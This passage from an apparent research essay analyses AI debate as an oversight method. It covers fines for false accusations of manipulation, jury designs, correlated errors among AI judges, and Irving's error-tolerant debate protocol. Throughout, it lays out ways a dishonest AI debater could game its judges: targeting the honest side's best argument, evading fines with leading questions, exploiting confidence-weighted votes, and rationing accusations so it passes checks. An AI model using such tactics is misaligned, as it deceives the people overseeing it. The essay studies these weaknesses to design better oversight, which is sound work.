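During training, a fine is a deduction from the debater's reward, so the designers can make it as large as they like. Premise 5 therefore depends on the rules and need not hold in every debate. Unlike Cohen's fixed 25% chance for the accuser, a fine can differ between true and false accusations, to the extent that the check can distinguish them.

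But an imperfect check will sometimes condemn a true accusation. Suppose an honest debater has been manipulated into a losing position and faces the same odds: a 20% chance of winning if it stays silent, and 50% if it accuses and the check does not condemn it. With a fine of 0.5, accusing is worthwhile only if the check condemns fewer than 30% of true accusations. A check that condemned 30% of all accusations, true or false, would deter honest and lying debaters equally. With a fine of 1, which is needed to deter the more desperate liar, the honest debater stays silent if the check condemns more than 20% of true accusations.

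The removal test does much better than this in the case it was designed for. With 356 judges per version, it rejects about 20% of true accusations when the device is worth 10 points, and 97.5% of false ones when the passage has no effect. If researchers tested every accusation, false ones would not be worth making even without a fine. Testing a random tenth of them would lower the average cost to about $320 per accusation, and a fine of 2.6 would then be enough to deter false ones. An honest accuser would still have an expected score of about 0.44, compared with 0.20 for staying silent.

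These figures hold only if the dishonest debater accuses passages that have no effect. It would do better to accuse the honest debater's clearest explanation, because the test would find a real effect there and the accusation would stand. True accusations also often fail when the manipulation is subtle. If a device raises the accused debater's win rate from 60% to 65%, a test of this size misses it about 72% of the time.

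OpenAI's research on debates between people ran into a related problem with cross-examination. In one version, each side was a team of two. When a team challenged an ambiguous statement, the speaker and the speaker's partner each explained what it meant. A member of the challenging team then guessed which explanation came from the partner, and a correct guess won the debate. One commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a dishonest team should challenge as soon as its chance of persuading the judge falls below 50%, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. Another participant agreed that this was a fatal flaw and thought a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning. The same should be true of baseless accusations of manipulation, but this is harder to ensure when the judge cannot tell which accusations are baseless.

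Debaters would also look for ways around a fine. They could ask "why is this story so neat?" instead of making an accusation. A rule against false accusations may not cover such a question, although the experiment with headlines suggests that it could do almost as much harm. If the fine went to the accused debater, as the zero-sum design would require, a debater could profit by looking manipulative on purpose. It might use a showy style that has no effect on judges and collect the fine when its opponent accused it of manipulation.

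### Juries

Instead of deterring false accusations, designers could use several judges, so that misleading one is not enough to win the debate. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

A jury helps if most of its members resist the accusation and their errors are independent. If a false accusation has a 30% chance of misleading each of seven judges, it misleads a majority about 13% of the time. If the chance is 60%, it misleads a majority about 71% of the time, so the jury does worse than one judge. A dishonest debater can choose its accusation and would look for one that works on most people. Carro and colleagues note that their debates used fixed, assigned statements, so they could not show how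 a jury copes with the worst claims an adversary might find. Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to test this.

A diverse panel of judges should help most if its members have different lay theories of bias. Extra judges add little if they all share the same theory. For example, accusing an argument of being too tidy works on people who distrust tidy stories, but may fail with people who think a simple explanation is usually the right one.

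AI judges seem to share many of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that the errors of judges running on the same model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so seven judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3. Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

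*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern. No jury of AI models was significantly more accurate than its best single member. In 82 of the 83 cases where a grading model called Jev was confidently wrong, a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer. Agreement this close could mean that some reference answers were wrong, but it gives little support to the idea that AI judges correct one another.

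Carro and colleagues found that only mixed panels of AI judges gained from discussion, as the last section described. They also tested adding people to a panel, but the result was inconclusive. When human judges discussed a debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

Weighting votes by confidence worked well for people in the same study, but it would let an accusation change the result by lowering judges' confidence, even if no judge changed sides. Suppose two judges favour the honest debater with a confidence of 80 each, and one favours the dishonest debater with 90. The honest debater wins by 160 to 90. If an accusation lowers the first two judges' confidence to 40 each, the dishonest debater wins by 90 to 80.

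### Allowing for some wrong judgments

Designers could also accept that judges will make some mistakes, and require arguments that survive them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. The debate breaks the statement into smaller questions for a person to answer. Bob may replace the person's answers with his own on any set of questions he chooses, up to a small share *ε* of the total. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only if she has an argument that withstands errors on any such set.

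Irving did not design this rule for accusations, but under it, a false accusation that makes the person misjudge a few questions achieves nothing that Bob could not already do openly. A true statement can still win, provided the argument for it doesn't depend on too few judgments. In the hospital debate, an argument that relied on a comparison with one neighbouring hospital would be vulnerable. If the honest debater could show the same fall in waits at ten other hospitals, Bob would have to overwrite the manager's judgment of nearly all of them.

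How much protection this gives depends on how the designers measure *ε*. If they count all the questions people might ever face, questions about one hospital's software are a tiny fraction, and Bob could overwrite every one. Wei Dai raised this difficulty in a comment on Irving's post, using the example of whether a computer program ever stops running. He also asked how anyone could measure *ε* when there are no correct answers to compare with people's judgments. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams could sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, he said, designers could raise *ε* until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, an option he called not amazing.

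Irving had already noted a related problem in the post, which is that trained debaters may steer towards strange questions on which people are often wrong, even if they are reliable on ordinary ones. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that tired or hurried people tend to make scattered mistakes, whereas manipulated people make predictable ones in a particular direction. Irving's rule can handle errors that all favour one side, because Bob chooses the most damaging errors he can, but it cannot handle manipulation or false accusations that push the share of wrong answers above *ε*.

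Irving would save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask it which questions in a random sample it would overwrite, to check that Bob stays within his limit. Researchers could use the same technique to measure how readily a debater makes accusations. They would give a saved copy a sample of arguments, some with known manipulation and some without, and count how many of each kind it calls manipulative. If it calls nearly all of them manipulative, the judge would have little reason to act on the debater's accusation against its current opponent. But training against this check would favour a dishonest debater that rarely makes accusations and saves them for close debates.
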